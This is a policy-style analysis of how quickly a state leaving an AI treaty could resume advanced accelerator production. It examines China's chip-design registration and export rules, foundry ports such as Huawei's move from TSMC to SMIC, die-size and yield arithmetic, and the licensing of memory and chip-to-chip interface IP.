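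Engineers' knowledge would probably be lost fastest. Engineers remember why a particular block needed a higher voltage, or which test failures they could ignore, and they rarely write all of it down. If an agreement banned work on better chips, design teams would gradually move to other jobs. Software would also become outdated, because someone has to extend the compiler for each new kind of model. Tom's Hardware noted in May 2026 that the 950PR was the only Chinese AI processor to support FP8. An older Chinese chip made from an archived design would lack that format, so developers would have to convert models to a less suitable one.

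How much a design's age matters also depends on how quickly other chips improve. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei plans to release one Ascend generation a year and expects each to roughly double performance. After three doublings, a 2029 design would have about eight times the performance of a 2026 one, so a fab making the 2026 design would need to produce about eight times as many chips to match it. A treaty that restricts chip design stops a state from preparing a better chip, but it also slows progress for every member, so an archived accelerator might still be close to the best available when the state left.

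### China's new rules on layouts and foreign manufacture

China has systematically revised its regulations on integrated-circuit layout designs for the first time since 2001. The changes took effect on 15 October 2026. Applicants for protection must now base their filings on genuine creative work and declare which parts of the layout are original. Anyone can ask the intellectual property office to cancel an improper registration. National Law Review's *China's Revised Circuit Layout Design Regulations Cover Photonic and Quantum Integrated Circuits* (2026) reports that damages can reach five times the usual amount in serious cases of deliberate copying.

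China's revised chip design regulations are intellectual property rules and, as The Straits Times' *China steps up protection for chip designs in revised regulations* points out, not export controls. They matter for a breakout mainly because they create records of chip designs. Under the implementing rules, in force since 30 October, a company must file an overall drawing of the layout, drawings of the layers that contain its original work, and the date it completed the design. If the chip is already on sale, the company must also submit at least four samples, packed so that the office can store them for at least ten years.

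Those records would give an inspector useful but incomplete evidence. According to National Law Review's *China's Implementing Rules for the Revised Integrated Circuit Layout Design Regulations* (2026), a company that has not yet sold its chip can keep up to half of the layout area confidential, and only state bodies performing their legal duties can see that part. Foreign inspectors would presumably need China's permission to see it. The filings are drawings for settling legal disputes, and a fab could not make masks from them. A company that wanted to hide a design could leave it unregistered, which would forfeit the legal protection but not prevent it from making the chip.

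In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that China's Commerce Ministry had asked companies about preventing foreign chipmakers from producing advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. Reuters could not verify the report (*China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, The Business Times, 2026). Such a ban would hurt designers at first, because Chinese fabs lag foreign ones and are already short of capacity. Over several years, though, it would push more companies to prepare layouts for SMIC and other domestic foundries, so China would have more designs ready to use if it left an agreement.

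The draft that appeared on 16 October was milder. It would require a licence to export design technology for 2.5D and 3D AI chips, in which dies sit side by side on a shared base or on top of one another, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). However, the ministry said that companies sending chips abroad for tape-out and manufacture would get automatic licences, in answers reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Comments on the draft were due by 15 November.

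Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies with the ministry, and will have to do so until the final list takes effect. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that no earlier revision of the list included such an interim system. The registrations should give the Chinese government a better idea of which designs have gone abroad, but would reveal much less about layouts that companies keep at home.

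### How to tell whether a state has a usable design

The best evidence that a state already holds usable chip designs is a recent chip from its own fab. Laboratories can cut open a chip bought on the market, measure its transistors and metal layers under a microscope, and often identify the foundry and process. If the chip was made recently and customers are running demanding models on it, the state almost certainly has a complete design package, including the software. China would meet both conditions today with Huawei's chips.

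During an agreement that had stopped production, inspectors would need the fab's records of tape-out dates, mask inventories and wafer starts to see which designs it had made and when it last made them. A design made in volume six months earlier would need little checking, but one last made four years earlier, before the fab replaced some of its machines, might take months to revive. Inspectors should also ask whether matching HBM is still available, because a lack of it could rule out an otherwise good design.

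Company announcements are weaker evidence. Xataka's November 2026 article *Huawei acelera su plan para diseñar chips sin depender de Occidente* cautiously reports a claim that Huawei and its partners have used a domestic design toolchain to prepare a large batch of chips for production. Product roadmaps call for similar caution, since a company can announce a chip long before it has a verified layout.

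A state whose fabs have only made other products is the hardest to judge. If it had secretly prepared an accelerator, the clearest sign would probably be a test chip, since engineers want to try new memory and chip-to-chip interfaces in silicon before committing to a full design. Test chips often share a wafer with other projects, so a fab could make one with little change to its normal work, and an inspector who checked only for finished accelerators would miss it.

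## Moving an existing accelerator design to another foundry's process

If a state left the agreement with only its own fabs, and its companies had designed their best accelerator for TSMC, its engineers would have to port the design before those fabs could start producing it. Huawei faced this problem in 2020, when US rules stopped TSMC from making its chips. Apple and Qualcomm have moved designs between foundries by choice.

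### What engineers keep and what they redo

A port normally starts from the RTL, so the engineers keep the architecture and most of the testbenches. If the chip's behaviour doesn't change, they can also keep the compiler and software libraries, which saves much of the work that a new accelerator needs.

Engineers first synthesize the RTL again using the new foundry's standard cells. This step is mostly automated, but it needs new timing data. O'Reilly's *Porting Designs to New Processes*, a passage from an introduction to EDA, explains that resistances and capacitances don't shrink in proportion to transistors, so engineers have to measure the gates again on each process.

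The result also depends on which cells the new foundry offers. TSMC's N6 process comes with a dense library and a faster one. Transistors in the faster cells have three fins (the thin upright strips of silicon that carry the current) instead of two, and designers use these cells on paths that would otherwise be too slow for the target clock speed. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which is made on SMIC's N+3 process, and found only two-fin cells (*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*). If N+3 has no faster library, a design that relied on TSMC's would need a lower clock speed or changes to its RTL.

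The engineers next discard every on-chip memory (SRAM) block and generate new ones with the new foundry's memory compiler. If the compiler doesn't offer a size or type that the accelerator uses, specialists have to draw it by hand or the architects have to do without it. SemiWiki describes a project to move a dual-port SRAM from one foundry's 40 nm process to another's 28 nm process. The old layout was full of bent gate shapes that the new design rules prohibited, and the memory cells had to be replaced. The conventional view was that such a block couldn't be migrated and needed a complete redesign.

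Floorplanning and power delivery depend heavily on experienced engineers. An accelerator that draws 700 watts at about 0.8 volts needs nearly 900 amps, and the new process's metal layers may carry that current less well than the old ones. The placement, clock-tree and routing tools then run largely on their own, although engineers have to tune them for the new process and fix the paths that still fail. The clock tree has to be rebuilt completely, because its balance depended on the delays of the old wires and buffers.

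The last digital step is sign-off, which is only as reliable as the new PDK. On both N+3 and N6, cells sit so close together that one cell can change the electrical behaviour of its neighbour. Ahmad and Wagner note that the PDK must model this effect accurately for the EDA tools to account for it. If a young foundry's models are slightly wrong, a ported design can pass sign-off and still fail once manufactured.

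Analogue circuits need the most specialist work. In an accelerator, these include the memory and chip-to-chip interfaces, as well as smaller blocks such as the phase-locked loops that generate its clocks and the sensors that track its temperature. The smaller blocks depend on exact voltages and on matched resistors and capacitors. For example, if the resistor material on the new process has a lower resistance, each resistor has to be longer and may not fit in its original space, according to SemiWiki's account of IN2FAB, a company that migrates designs.

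Automated migration tools are improving, but nearly all the evidence comes from companies that sell them. SemiWiki's *Analog IC Migration Using AI* describes its writer's first job, a memory-chip port that took many months of manual work, and says that analogue circuits have proved much harder to automate than digital ones. Another SemiWiki article credits software from the vendor Sagantec with cutting a 20-week layout job to one week. In Synopsys' *Showcasing AI-Driven Analog Design Migration at Samsung SAFE Forum*, an engineer moves an analogue layout to a 5 nm process with very little manual clean-up, but he validates the result in simulation, which is much weaker evidence than a working chip. Vendors also tune these tools for foundries that cooperate with them, and a withdrawing state's fab might not be one. For the HBM PHY and the SerDes, the state would more likely look for blocks already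 proven on its process.

A state that had the finished layout but not the RTL would have a harder job. For old digital blocks with missing timing files, IN2FAB converts the drawn shapes directly, keeping every cell and wire in its original position. That seems workable between similar processes. Between dissimilar ones, the copied circuit would probably miss its timing targets, and engineers would struggle to redesign the slow parts without the RTL.

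### What a less dense process does to the die

Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre and put TSMC's 5 nm process at about 138 million. Both figures describe small logic cells packed as tightly as the rules allow, and real chips average less, but the ratio gives a rough idea of how much a ported chip would grow. Nvidia's H100 covers 814 mm² on TSMC's 5 nm family. If about 150 mm² of that is analogue circuitry, which hardly changes size between processes (the 150 is an assumption), then

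ported area = 664 × (138 ÷ 113.4) + 150 ≈ 958 mm²

The ported H100 would exceed the 858 mm² limit for one exposure, so SMIC could not print it as a single die. The designers would have to remove about 100 mm² or split the chip.

Removing processor cores saves limited area because they fill only part of the die. CSET analyzed Huawei's Ascend 910, an accelerator that TSMC began making in 2019. Each of its 32 AI cores took up 5.7 mm² of a 456 mm² die, so together they filled only about 40 percent of it. CSET calculated that removing six cores would shrink the die to 422 mm². That would have cut the number of cores by 19 percent but the area by only 7.5 percent, and saving 100 mm² would have meant removing 17 or 18 cores. Designers would more likely trim both the cores and the on-chip memory, but each megabyte of memory removed causes more frequent delays while data arrives from HBM.

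Splitting the chip into two dies keeps all its circuits and improves yield, the share of dies that work. In the simplest model of yield, faults occur at random and the share of good dies is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of faults per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. Assuming D is 0.2, 18 percent of 858 mm² dies would work, compared with 42 percent of dies half that size. Actual yields for large dies are higher because designers switch off faulty cores and sell the dies with the remaining cores, but an immature process still reduces yield more for large dies than for small ones.

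However, splitting the design across several dies takes more work than a simple port. The architects have to decide which circuits go on which die, add links between the dies, and verify the new arrangement. The package needs an interposer (a base, usually of silicon, with very dense wiring) to connect the dies to each other and to the memory, and the software may have to account for slower data transfer between dies.

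Huawei has already moved an accelerator design to another foundry. Its Ascend 910C combines two dies of about 665 mm² each, and the Ascend 950 uses two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, thinks Huawei probably made the dies smaller to improve yield, since the 950 depends much more heavily on SMIC. The first Ascend 910 already had a separate die for input and output, made on an older 16 nm process. Splitting a design this way makes it easier to port, because some of the difficult analogue circuits can stay on their existing process. But the 910's HBM interfaces were on the main die, as die photographs in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* show.

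### Ports that companies chose to make

Apple's A9 processor, used in the 2015 iPhone 6s, is the cleanest comparison of one design on two processes. Samsung made it on a 14 nm process and TSMC on a 16 nm one. The reverse-engineering firm Chipworks measured Samsung's die at 96 mm² and TSMC's at 104.5 mm², about 9 percent larger. According to AnandTech's *Dual Sourcing A9*, Apple reused the architecture but had to design the physical chip twice, which nearly doubled the cost of tape-out and of bring-up, the work of getting first silicon to run at the intended speed and yield. AnandTech inferred this from how the industry works, not from Apple's figures. It could not say which version was faster, because chips of the same design vary in quality and it did not have data on enough phones to compare the two groups.

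Apple's A9 shows that an experienced team with two willing foundries can finish two layouts for the same product launch. Because Apple prepared both versions in parallel, the A9 can't be used to measure how long it takes to move an existing design to another foundry.

Qualcomm moved a phone chip from Samsung's 4 nm process to TSMC's. Phones with the Samsung-made Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 went on sale from December 2021, and Qualcomm announced the TSMC-made Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1 on 20 May 2022. Android Police was told that the two designs were essentially identical. Gwennap, in *Dimensity 9000 now available in Plus Size*, expected phones with the new chip in the third quarter, which would put them on sale seven to ten months after the first phones. The port itself may well have taken longer, as Qualcomm could have started it before the first version went on sale.

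AnandTech's *Qualcomm Announces Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1* reports that Qualcomm raised the main processor core's clock by 7 percent, the other cores' by around 12 percent and the graphics unit's by 10 percent. Qualcomm also claimed 30 percent better power efficiency for the processor and graphics cores. Shaik (2022), in *Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1 processor goes official with higher power efficiency*, gives Qualcomm's figure as 15 percent. The two numbers may describe different things, and neither is an independent measurement. Qualcomm was moving to a better process, where most timing problems get easier, while a withdrawing state that lost access to TSMC would be moving to a worse one.

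### Huawei's phone chips after TSMC

Huawei's first reported move to SMIC looks very fast. In April 2020 Reuters reported that HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm, had begun directing some of its engineers in late 2019 to design for SMIC instead of TSMC. South China Morning Post's *Huawei chip unit said to be switching orders from TSMC to SMIC* carried the story, and TechNode's *Huawei shifts chip production away from Taiwan firms in favor of mainland* (2020) gives its date. About a month later SMIC announced mass production of the Kirin 710A, a version of the Kirin 710, a 2018 phone processor that TSMC had made on a 12 nm process. SMIC used its 14 nm process, and the new chip ran at up to 2 GHz, compared with 2.2 GHz for the original, according to Notebookcheck's *HiSilicon Kirin 710 vs HiSilicon Kirin 710A*.

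Those dates suggest a port of about six months, but it probably took longer. SMIC's Shanghai employees already had phones containing the chip when PhoneArena's *The 14nm Kirin 710A is SMIC's first chip made for Huawei* appeared. Because wafers spend months in the fab, HiSilicon must have taped out by early 2020, and it would normally have tried test silicon before that. Either the team worked unusually quickly or the project began before the date Reuters' source gave. Conditions were also fairly favorable, since the two processes were close in density, the chip was small and not especially fast, and Huawei could still buy from TSMC if the port failed.

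HiSilicon later moved a chip with much more analogue circuitry, the Hi1105, which handles Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite positioning. TechInsights' *A Tale of Two Foundries* compared a Hi1105 from a 2020 Huawei phone, made by TSMC at 28 nm, with one from a 2023 phone. It attributed the newer chip to HLMC, a Chinese foundry, based on features of the die and the process. The two chips had similar floorplans and circuit functions, so HiSilicon had evidently ported its radio circuits. The three years between the phones are a poor guide to how long that took, and 28 nm is a mature process. Still, the case is some evidence that Chinese engineers can port analogue designs without the original foundry's help.

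The move that drew the most attention was from TSMC's 5 nm process, used for the Kirin 9000 in 2020, to SMIC's N+2 process, used for the Kirin 9000s in 2023. Analysts disagreed about the new chip at first. TrendForce estimated that it was about 30 percent larger than the old one. Yole Group confirmed that the manufacturing was different but only assumed that SMIC had done it. TechInsights, which takes chips apart, identified SMIC from features on the die and measured the area at 107 mm², compared with 105 mm² for the old chip.

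A 2 percent increase in die area is far too small for a straight port. Based on the dimensions Ahmad and Wagner give, N+2's standard cells are about 22 percent larger than N+3's, which implies a density of roughly 93 million transistors per square millimetre. A copy of the 5 nm chip at that density would have measured around 150 mm². Huawei kept the die small by using its own processor cores and graphics unit and cutting the AI block from two large cores and one small core to one of each. The Kirin 9000s is better described as a new chip with some inherited parts. The three years it took also include the time SMIC needed to develop N+2, so they are a poor guide to how long a port to an existing process would take.

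Parts of a chip shrank by different amounts in a later move between two of SMIC's own processes. Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin 9020, made on N+2, with the Kirin 9030, made on N+3. They found that a nearly unchanged processor core shrank by about 22 percent and a block of cache by 18 percent, but the smallest cores shrank by less. A single density ratio, like the one in the H100 example, is therefore only a first guess.

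### The Ascend 910 and the trouble with its dates

Huawei's experience with its Ascend accelerators is the closest match to a withdrawing state's situation. TSMC stopped making the first Ascend 910 in 2020. The chip's successor, the 910B, first appeared in Huawei's technical documents in October 2022, and CSET concluded that Huawei had needed at least two years to redesign the chip and get it made in China. Besides changing the process, Huawei raised the clock speed, added a second vector unit to each AI core, enlarged the shared on-chip memory from 32 MB to 192 MB and moved to a newer kind of HBM. The listed peak rose from 320 to 400 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. CSET attributes a quarter of that gain to a change in how Huawei counted, so the hardware improvement was about 60 trillion.

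Die photographs by Kurnalsalts, an independent analyst, show that the main die grew 46 percent, from 456 to 666 mm², while the core count fell from 32 to 25. Tom's Hardware thought a less dense SMIC process was the natural explanation and substantially enhanced cores an unlikely one. But the extra memory must account for part of the growth. At the cache density Ahmad and Wagner measured on N+2, another 160 MB takes up about 61 mm², more than a quarter of the increase.

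A more serious problem with treating the 910B as a port to SMIC is that TSMC reportedly made dies for it. In a passage quoted by TechPowerUp, SemiAnalysis wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs, and that all of them contained TSMC dies. Huawei had got these dies through another company, Sophgo. Notebookcheck reports that a later teardown of a 910C also found TSMC dies. SemiAnalysis put the number of dies Huawei obtained this way at more than 2.9 million. It also counted SMIC dies in Huawei's output, so the two foundries probably made the same product, as Samsung and TSMC did with the A9.

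The large die in the photographs may therefore have come from TSMC, in which case its size is not evidence of SMIC's density. The two years in CSET's account run from the ban to the date of a document, and nobody has published a date for the first 910B shown to have been made by SMIC. It is fairly certain that Huawei had a redesigned accelerator within about two years and that SMIC was making Ascend dies in quantity by 2025.

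The port may also have been easier than most. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, SMIC's N+2 is said to be a close copy of TSMC's N7. If so, the cell sizes and wire spacings would have been familiar to engineers who had designed for TSMC. But Ahmad and Wagner's measurements suggest the copy isn't exact. In N+2, the lowest layer of vertical wires has three wires for every two gates, while in N6, a refinement of N7, it has one wire per gate. A cell drawn for one grid would not line up with the other, so Huawei would still have had to redo placement and routing.

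### How far these cases predict a port without support

Companies that port designs commercially have outside help. Apple and Qualcomm could call on engineers at both foundries and at their tool suppliers, and could choose IP blocks already proven on each process. When the first silicon missed its target speed, the foundry had a commercial reason to help find out why. A withdrawing state would lose most of this help from abroad, and perhaps updates to its design tools.

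Huawei comes closer to those conditions, but it is uncertain how much help it had. Ahmad and Wagner point out that it shipped several phone processors on N+2 and N+3 while cut off from Western EDA vendors, and conclude that it had working domestic tools before the Kirin 9030. Richardson and Aarne assumed that the first of those processors relied on American software obtained some other way. Both views are inferred from finished chips, which don't show what software was used to design them.

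In some respects, moving a design would be easier for a state than for a company. The state's fab and designers would answer to the same government, so the fab could adjust its process to suit one important chip. The state could also accept missed speed targets, as Huawei has to some extent. Huawei sold phones with the Kirin 9030 even though two of the chip's three kinds of processor core failed to hold their rated top speeds in tests.

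A state with several fabs could also transfer the manufacturing process to another fab instead of adapting the design. SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Chinese foundry group HLMC/Hua Hong, at the government's direction according to Ahmad and Wagner. If HLMC/Hua Hong reproduces a process closely enough, a layout for SMIC would need only new checks and small corrections. This would help China make an existing accelerator in more factories, but it would not help a state whose only suitable layouts are for a foreign foundry's process.

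These cases suggest that a team that wrote the RTL can move a modest digital chip onto an established process of similar density in well under a year. Huawei's two-year move is the only real precedent for an accelerator that has to be cut down or split and given new memory interfaces on a less dense process. Two years may overstate the time needed, because Huawei also improved the chip and had to wait for SMIC's process to mature, but other states could take longer because few have a design team as experienced as HiSilicon's.

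Better evidence is obtainable. If someone found a 910B with a SMIC die, they could compare it with one from TSMC and measure the difference in area directly, as Chipworks did with the A9. HiSilicon's tape-out dates and number of respins would distinguish the work of porting from the work of redesign, but Huawei has no reason to release them. A slower but more general test would be to have two teams port the same open-source accelerator RTL to an unfamiliar process, one with the vendors' support and one without, and record the engineer-months each takes to reach a clean sign-off. They would need to manufacture the chips to learn anything about the analogue blocks. Other Chinese companies may provide more cases sooner. Alibaba still relies partly on foreign foundries, and if it moves an accelerator to SMIC or HLMC, the difference between the two versions should be easier to interpret than Huawei's,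 provided the new version doesn't also turn out to contain TSMC dies.

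## Licensed interface blocks for memory and chip-to-chip links

Porting an accelerator's RTL doesn't produce the circuits that connect the chip to its memory and to other chips, and without them it can do very little. The example array has 65,536 multiply-add units running at 1 GHz. For a language model with 50 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers, generating one token (a word or part of a word) takes roughly one multiply-add per parameter, which the array could finish in 0.76 milliseconds. But the chip also has to read all 50 GB of parameters from memory. Four stacks of HBM3 running at 6.4 gigabits per second (Gbps) per data wire supply about 3.3 terabytes a second, so the reading takes 15 milliseconds and the array is idle about 95 percent of the time.

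Operators reduce this waste by serving many users at once, since the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. But it must read each user's stored context separately, so memory speed still limits how many users it can serve.

The largest models don't fit on one accelerator, and training them spreads the work over thousands of chips that exchange results after every step. Nvidia's H100 can send 450 GB a second to neighbouring chips and receive data at the same rate. A chip without fast links could still run small models, but it would be nearly useless for training large ones.

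### What the three kinds of link do

An HBM stack sits a few millimetres from the processor, on the same interposer. The memory controller determines which data to read or write and in what order. The PHY turns those instructions into voltages on the wires and the returning voltages into bits.

The difficulty is reading each bit at the right moment. At 9.6 Gbps, the top speed listed in Synopsys' *HBM3 PHY*, each bit lasts 104 picoseconds, and the 1,024 data wires don't deliver their bits at exactly the same time. At start-up, the PHY therefore runs a routine called training, which sends known patterns, tries different sampling times and reference voltages, and keeps the settings that leave the most room for error. Engineers plot that room as an "eye", the clear area between a signal's high and low levels.

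Synopsys' *HBM4 PHY Datasheet* describes a product whose high-speed circuits come as finished layout and whose training logic and self-tests come as RTL. Synopsys' *HBM4 PHY* gives a limit of 12 Gbps per data wire, at which one HBM4 stack could move about 3 terabytes a second.

The best settings change as the chip warms up. A 7 nm design listed in Design & Reuse's online IP catalogue as *HBM3 PHY IP at 7nm* corrects its impedance and clock timing without interrupting the data. GUC, a Taiwanese chip-design company, monitors every wire in its 5 nm HBM3 PHY so that a spare can replace a failing one in time.

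A SerDes sends data much further, across a circuit board or along a cable, over far fewer wires. Current accelerators use lanes of about 112 Gbps, and the newest use 224. At 112 Gbps, a SerDes usually encodes two bits in each symbol by using four voltage levels, so a symbol lasts about 18 picoseconds. Copper weakens high frequencies more than low ones, which smears each symbol into the next. A passive copper cable works over roughly 2 metres at 112 Gbps per lane and 1 metre at 224. The receiver has to undo the smearing and recover the clock from the data, because no separate wire carries the clock signal. Siemens' *Chiplet IP on TSMC 3DFabric* describes a design by Alphawave Semi, a British company, that does much of this with digital signal processing. The H100's 450 GB a second requires 36 lanes in each direction, each carrying 100 Gbps.

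Die-to-die links join dies inside one package. Their wires are very short, so the circuits need much less signal correction and designers can fit in many more wires. GUC makes a link for UCIe, an open standard for these connections. According to TechPowerUp, GUC's link runs at 32 Gbps per lane and moves 10 terabits a second through each millimetre of die edge, counting both directions. A state that split a large accelerator into two dies, as Huawei did, would also need a die-to-die link.

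### Why each block belongs to one process

A PHY depends on the exact strength of its drivers, how closely pairs of transistors match, and how much noise the power supply adds, all of which change from one foundry to another. Vendors therefore make and measure a test chip on each process before they sell the block as silicon-proven on that process. GUC keeps separate versions for TSMC's 7, 5 and 3 nm processes. Renesas, a Japanese chipmaker that also licenses IP, lists SerDes blocks for 14 processes. The only SMIC process on the list is 40 nm, which is far too old for a competitive accelerator.

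Simulation can't show whether a new PHY works, partly because the signal passes through parts that other companies made. In *World's First HBM4 IP Test Chip*, Murdock (2026) writes for Synopsys that even first silicon doesn't reduce the risk enough, and that engineers have to test the controller, PHY, package, interposer and memory together. Synopsys' test chip, made on a 3 nm process, ran at 9.2 Gbps with real HBM. The memory could go no faster, so the test didn't show whether the design can reach its claimed limit of 12 Gbps.

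The blocks can also interfere with each other. I-Connect007 reports that Cadence proved its 112 Gbps SerDes on a large 7 nm chip from GUC that also carried an HBM3 PHY and a die-to-die link. This test was more demanding than measuring the SerDes alone and closer to a real accelerator, which has all three blocks.

OPENEDGES, a South Korean IP company, got its 7 nm HBM3 test chip running at 6.4 Gbps within the first month and later reached 7.2 Gbps. In an announcement carried by TechPowerUp, the company said that only a handful of vendors had done this, because slots on shared test wafers and HBM samples were both scarce. A withdrawing state could give its designers enough test wafers, but they would still need working HBM stacks to test against.

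### What a new PHY costs in time and money

GUC's announcements contain the clearest dates. On 3 April 2025, GUC announced the tape-out of an HBM4 controller and PHY for TSMC's N3P process (GUC, 2025). On 22 April 2026, it announced that it had demonstrated an HBM4 interface running at 12 Gbps with a partner's memory on TSMC's 3 nm technology. A little over a year passed between the two announcements, not counting the design work before tape-out.

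That year may overstate the testing time. GUC could have had good lab results months before it showed them to customers, and HBM4 memory was new. But GUC had already put the previous generation of PHY into customers' products and works closely with TSMC, so a team designing its first HBM PHY for a young process would probably need longer. If each test chip took three months to make and three more to measure and correct, every failed attempt would add about half a year.

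Vendors say very little about what a PHY costs to develop. Some licence prices are public because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) penalised Cadence for selling to a Chinese military university through an alias. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists seven IP deals between 2015 and 2020, one of them only attempted, at $0.3 million to $2.4 million each. The list doesn't name the blocks, and the prices are a poor guide to development cost because a vendor can sell the same block to many customers.

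Synopsys (2025) reported in its September 2025 earnings call that its IP division had quarterly revenue of $428 million and an adjusted operating margin of 20.1 percent, so the division spent about $340 million that quarter. That paid for the whole catalogue, which includes processor and security blocks as well as interfaces. A few PHYs would take only a small part of that, which a government could afford.

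Experienced engineers would be harder to find. Sassine Ghazi, Synopsys' chief executive, said on the call that customers wanted more IP than his large team could deliver, and that the company could not redirect those engineers within 90 days. Synopsys had also invested heavily in IP for one foundry's process but did not get the sales it expected. Ghazi said future sales would depend on what that foundry did with its technology, which suggests that IP blocks designed for one foundry's process are worth little elsewhere.

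### What a licence covers

Synopsys and Cadence have the broadest catalogues of interface blocks. Alphawave Semi had more than 235 blocks at the end of 2023, according to its *FY 2023 Results* (2024), and had taped out HBM3 and UCIe PHYs on TSMC's 3 nm process. Important suppliers are therefore based in the United States (Synopsys and Cadence), Britain (Alphawave), Taiwan (GUC) and South Korea (OPENEDGES). A treaty coalition would need the cooperation of all four governments to cut off a state that had left the treaty.

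*Understanding the Semiconductor Intellectual Property (SIP) Business Process*, an industry guide, lists several ways vendors sell IP, including licences per use, licences for a period, royalties and broader access deals, with maintenance and support listed separately. Per-use licences can be narrow. Under the *Commercial IP Technology License Agreement* of Rambus, a US company, each new chip design that a customer tapes out counts as a separate use. So does a changed version of an existing chip, unless the customer is only fixing errors or improving yield, speed or reliability within the original specification. Customers buy support separately for each use. They may not modify the IP without permission, and Rambus accepts no liability if export rules prevent it from delivering or supporting the IP.

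If a Rambus contract expires, the customer can usually keep making chips it has already designed, but it has to stop developing new ones and destroy its copies of the files. If Rambus ends the contract because the customer broke it, the customer also loses the right to manufacture. Rambus sold its PHY business to Cadence in 2023 and now mainly licenses digital blocks, so contracts for a hard PHY may differ in detail.

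US rules treat IP separately from design software. BIS classed the blocks Cadence sold as technology, under category 3E991, and most of the software under 3D991. A government could restrict one without the other, though the letters BIS sent to the three main EDA vendors in May 2025 reportedly covered both. Kirkland & Ellis' client note *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* says the letters also barred updates, patches and other services for software customers had already installed.

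The restrictions lasted six weeks, but Ghazi said they affected Chinese customers for longer. Customers wondered whether they could finish and tape out a chip if they started one with Synopsys' IP. Reuters reported that Ghazi blamed the restrictions for part of the shortfall in IP sales. He had a commercial reason to blame Washington, but he also blamed the foundry customer and his own company's decisions. The customers' worry was reasonable, because a company partway through a design needs the vendor to correct faults in the block, answer questions about the package and help interpret the first silicon.

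### If the state ignores the licence

A government that had left a treaty to build superintelligence would hardly stop because a contract required it to destroy some files, and the vendor would have no practical way to enforce the contract. Technical protection is also weaker for these blocks than for software. BIS found that Huawei and SMIC had downloaded Cadence software after the United States restricted them, but they never received the keys needed to run most of it. A finished PHY layout doesn't need a key, so an engineer can place it in a new chip design and the fab can print it. The RTL parts may be encrypted, but in a form that ordinary design tools can read, and the state would probably have some of those tools.

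So a state could reuse any block it already had for its own manufacturing process in as many new chips as it liked. It might have to accept known faults and would lose the vendor's help, but neither seems likely to stop an experienced team that has already built a working chip around the block.

A state whose companies designed for a foreign foundry would be in a much worse position. The companies would have no vendor-supplied PHY for a process that vendors had never supported, and they might not even have the complete layout of the version they had licensed. Some suppliers give designers only the block's outline and a description of its electrical behaviour, and the foundry inserts the full layout after tape-out.

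The same goes for new memory, since a state cannot upgrade an HBM3 PHY to HBM4 with a patch. Stolen schematics or RTL from a newer PHY would help its engineers, perhaps a lot, by showing which circuit designs work. The engineers would still have to resize the analogue circuits for their own transistors and make test chips.

Ignoring licences therefore helps most where the state already makes accelerators. It does little for a state whose fabs have made only phone processors, unless that state finds someone else to supply interface blocks for its process.

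### Blocks for Chinese processes

China has several possible sources of interface IP for its own fabs, and the evidence for them varies a great deal:

- Huawei has shown working interfaces in products. SMIC makes the Ascend 950PR on its N+3 process, and the chip needs both a memory interface and links to other accelerators. Outsiders can't tell from this who designed the blocks or how close they come to their advertised speeds. The older 910B and 910C are weaker evidence for SMIC's N+2 process, because TSMC made many of their dies.
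- Innosilicon, a Chinese IP company, offers an HBM3 PHY and controller for SMIC, according to Design & Reuse's *HBM3 PHY&Controller_SMIC*. The entry is undated and names no customer's chip. Design & Reuse lists a TSMC version too, so Innosilicon may have adapted one design to both foundries.
- VeriSilicon and WiseWave, two Chinese companies, held multi-year subscription licences from Alphawave, according to Alphawave's *Q3 2022 Trading and Business Update* (2022). Those licences would help a Chinese fab only if someone had made versions of the blocks for its process.

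Other Chinese firms, including Akrostar and MSquare, sell interface IP. A teardown of a customer's chip would be the best test of their claims and Innosilicon's.

The available memory may determine which interface blocks are useful. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* says CXMT is preparing to make HBM3 by the end of 2026. If it succeeds, a Chinese accelerator cut off from foreign memory would need an HBM3 PHY, which Innosilicon advertises. Losing access to Western HBM4 designs would then matter less for a few years.

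Other Chinese companies compete with Huawei, so they wouldn't automatically get its interfaces. A government preparing for a breakout could order Huawei to share them, which would probably be the quickest way for a second Chinese designer to get a proven PHY at SMIC.

### What the fallbacks cost

A state without a modern PHY could use an older kind of memory. The table applies the 50 GB example to four options. It uses Synopsys' figure of 460 GB a second per stack for HBM2E, and takes the speed of DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers, from Synopsys' *Industry’s Broadest IP Portfolio for TSMC N3E Achieves First-Pass Silicon Success*.

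| Memory | Total speed | Time to read 50 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Four HBM4 stacks at 12 Gbps per wire | 12.3 TB/s | 4 ms |
| Four HBM3 stacks at 6.4 Gbps | 3.3 TB/s | 15 ms |
| Four HBM2E stacks at 3.6 Gbps | 1.8 TB/s | 27 ms |
| Eight DDR5 channels at 8.4 Gbps | 0.54 TB/s | 93 ms |

Using HBM2E instead of HBM3 would nearly double the time for work limited by memory speed. To compensate, the state would need almost twice as many stacks, and it would probably already be short of HBM. DDR5 is easier to obtain, but in this example it is about six times slower than HBM3 and uses much more energy per bit moved. Slower memory matters less in training, where the chip applies each parameter to many examples before reading the next.

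Some designers keep the whole model in on-chip memory. Groq's first accelerator has about 230 MB of it, so holding the 50 GB model would take more than 200 chips. This design needs no HBM PHY but requires many chip-to-chip links.

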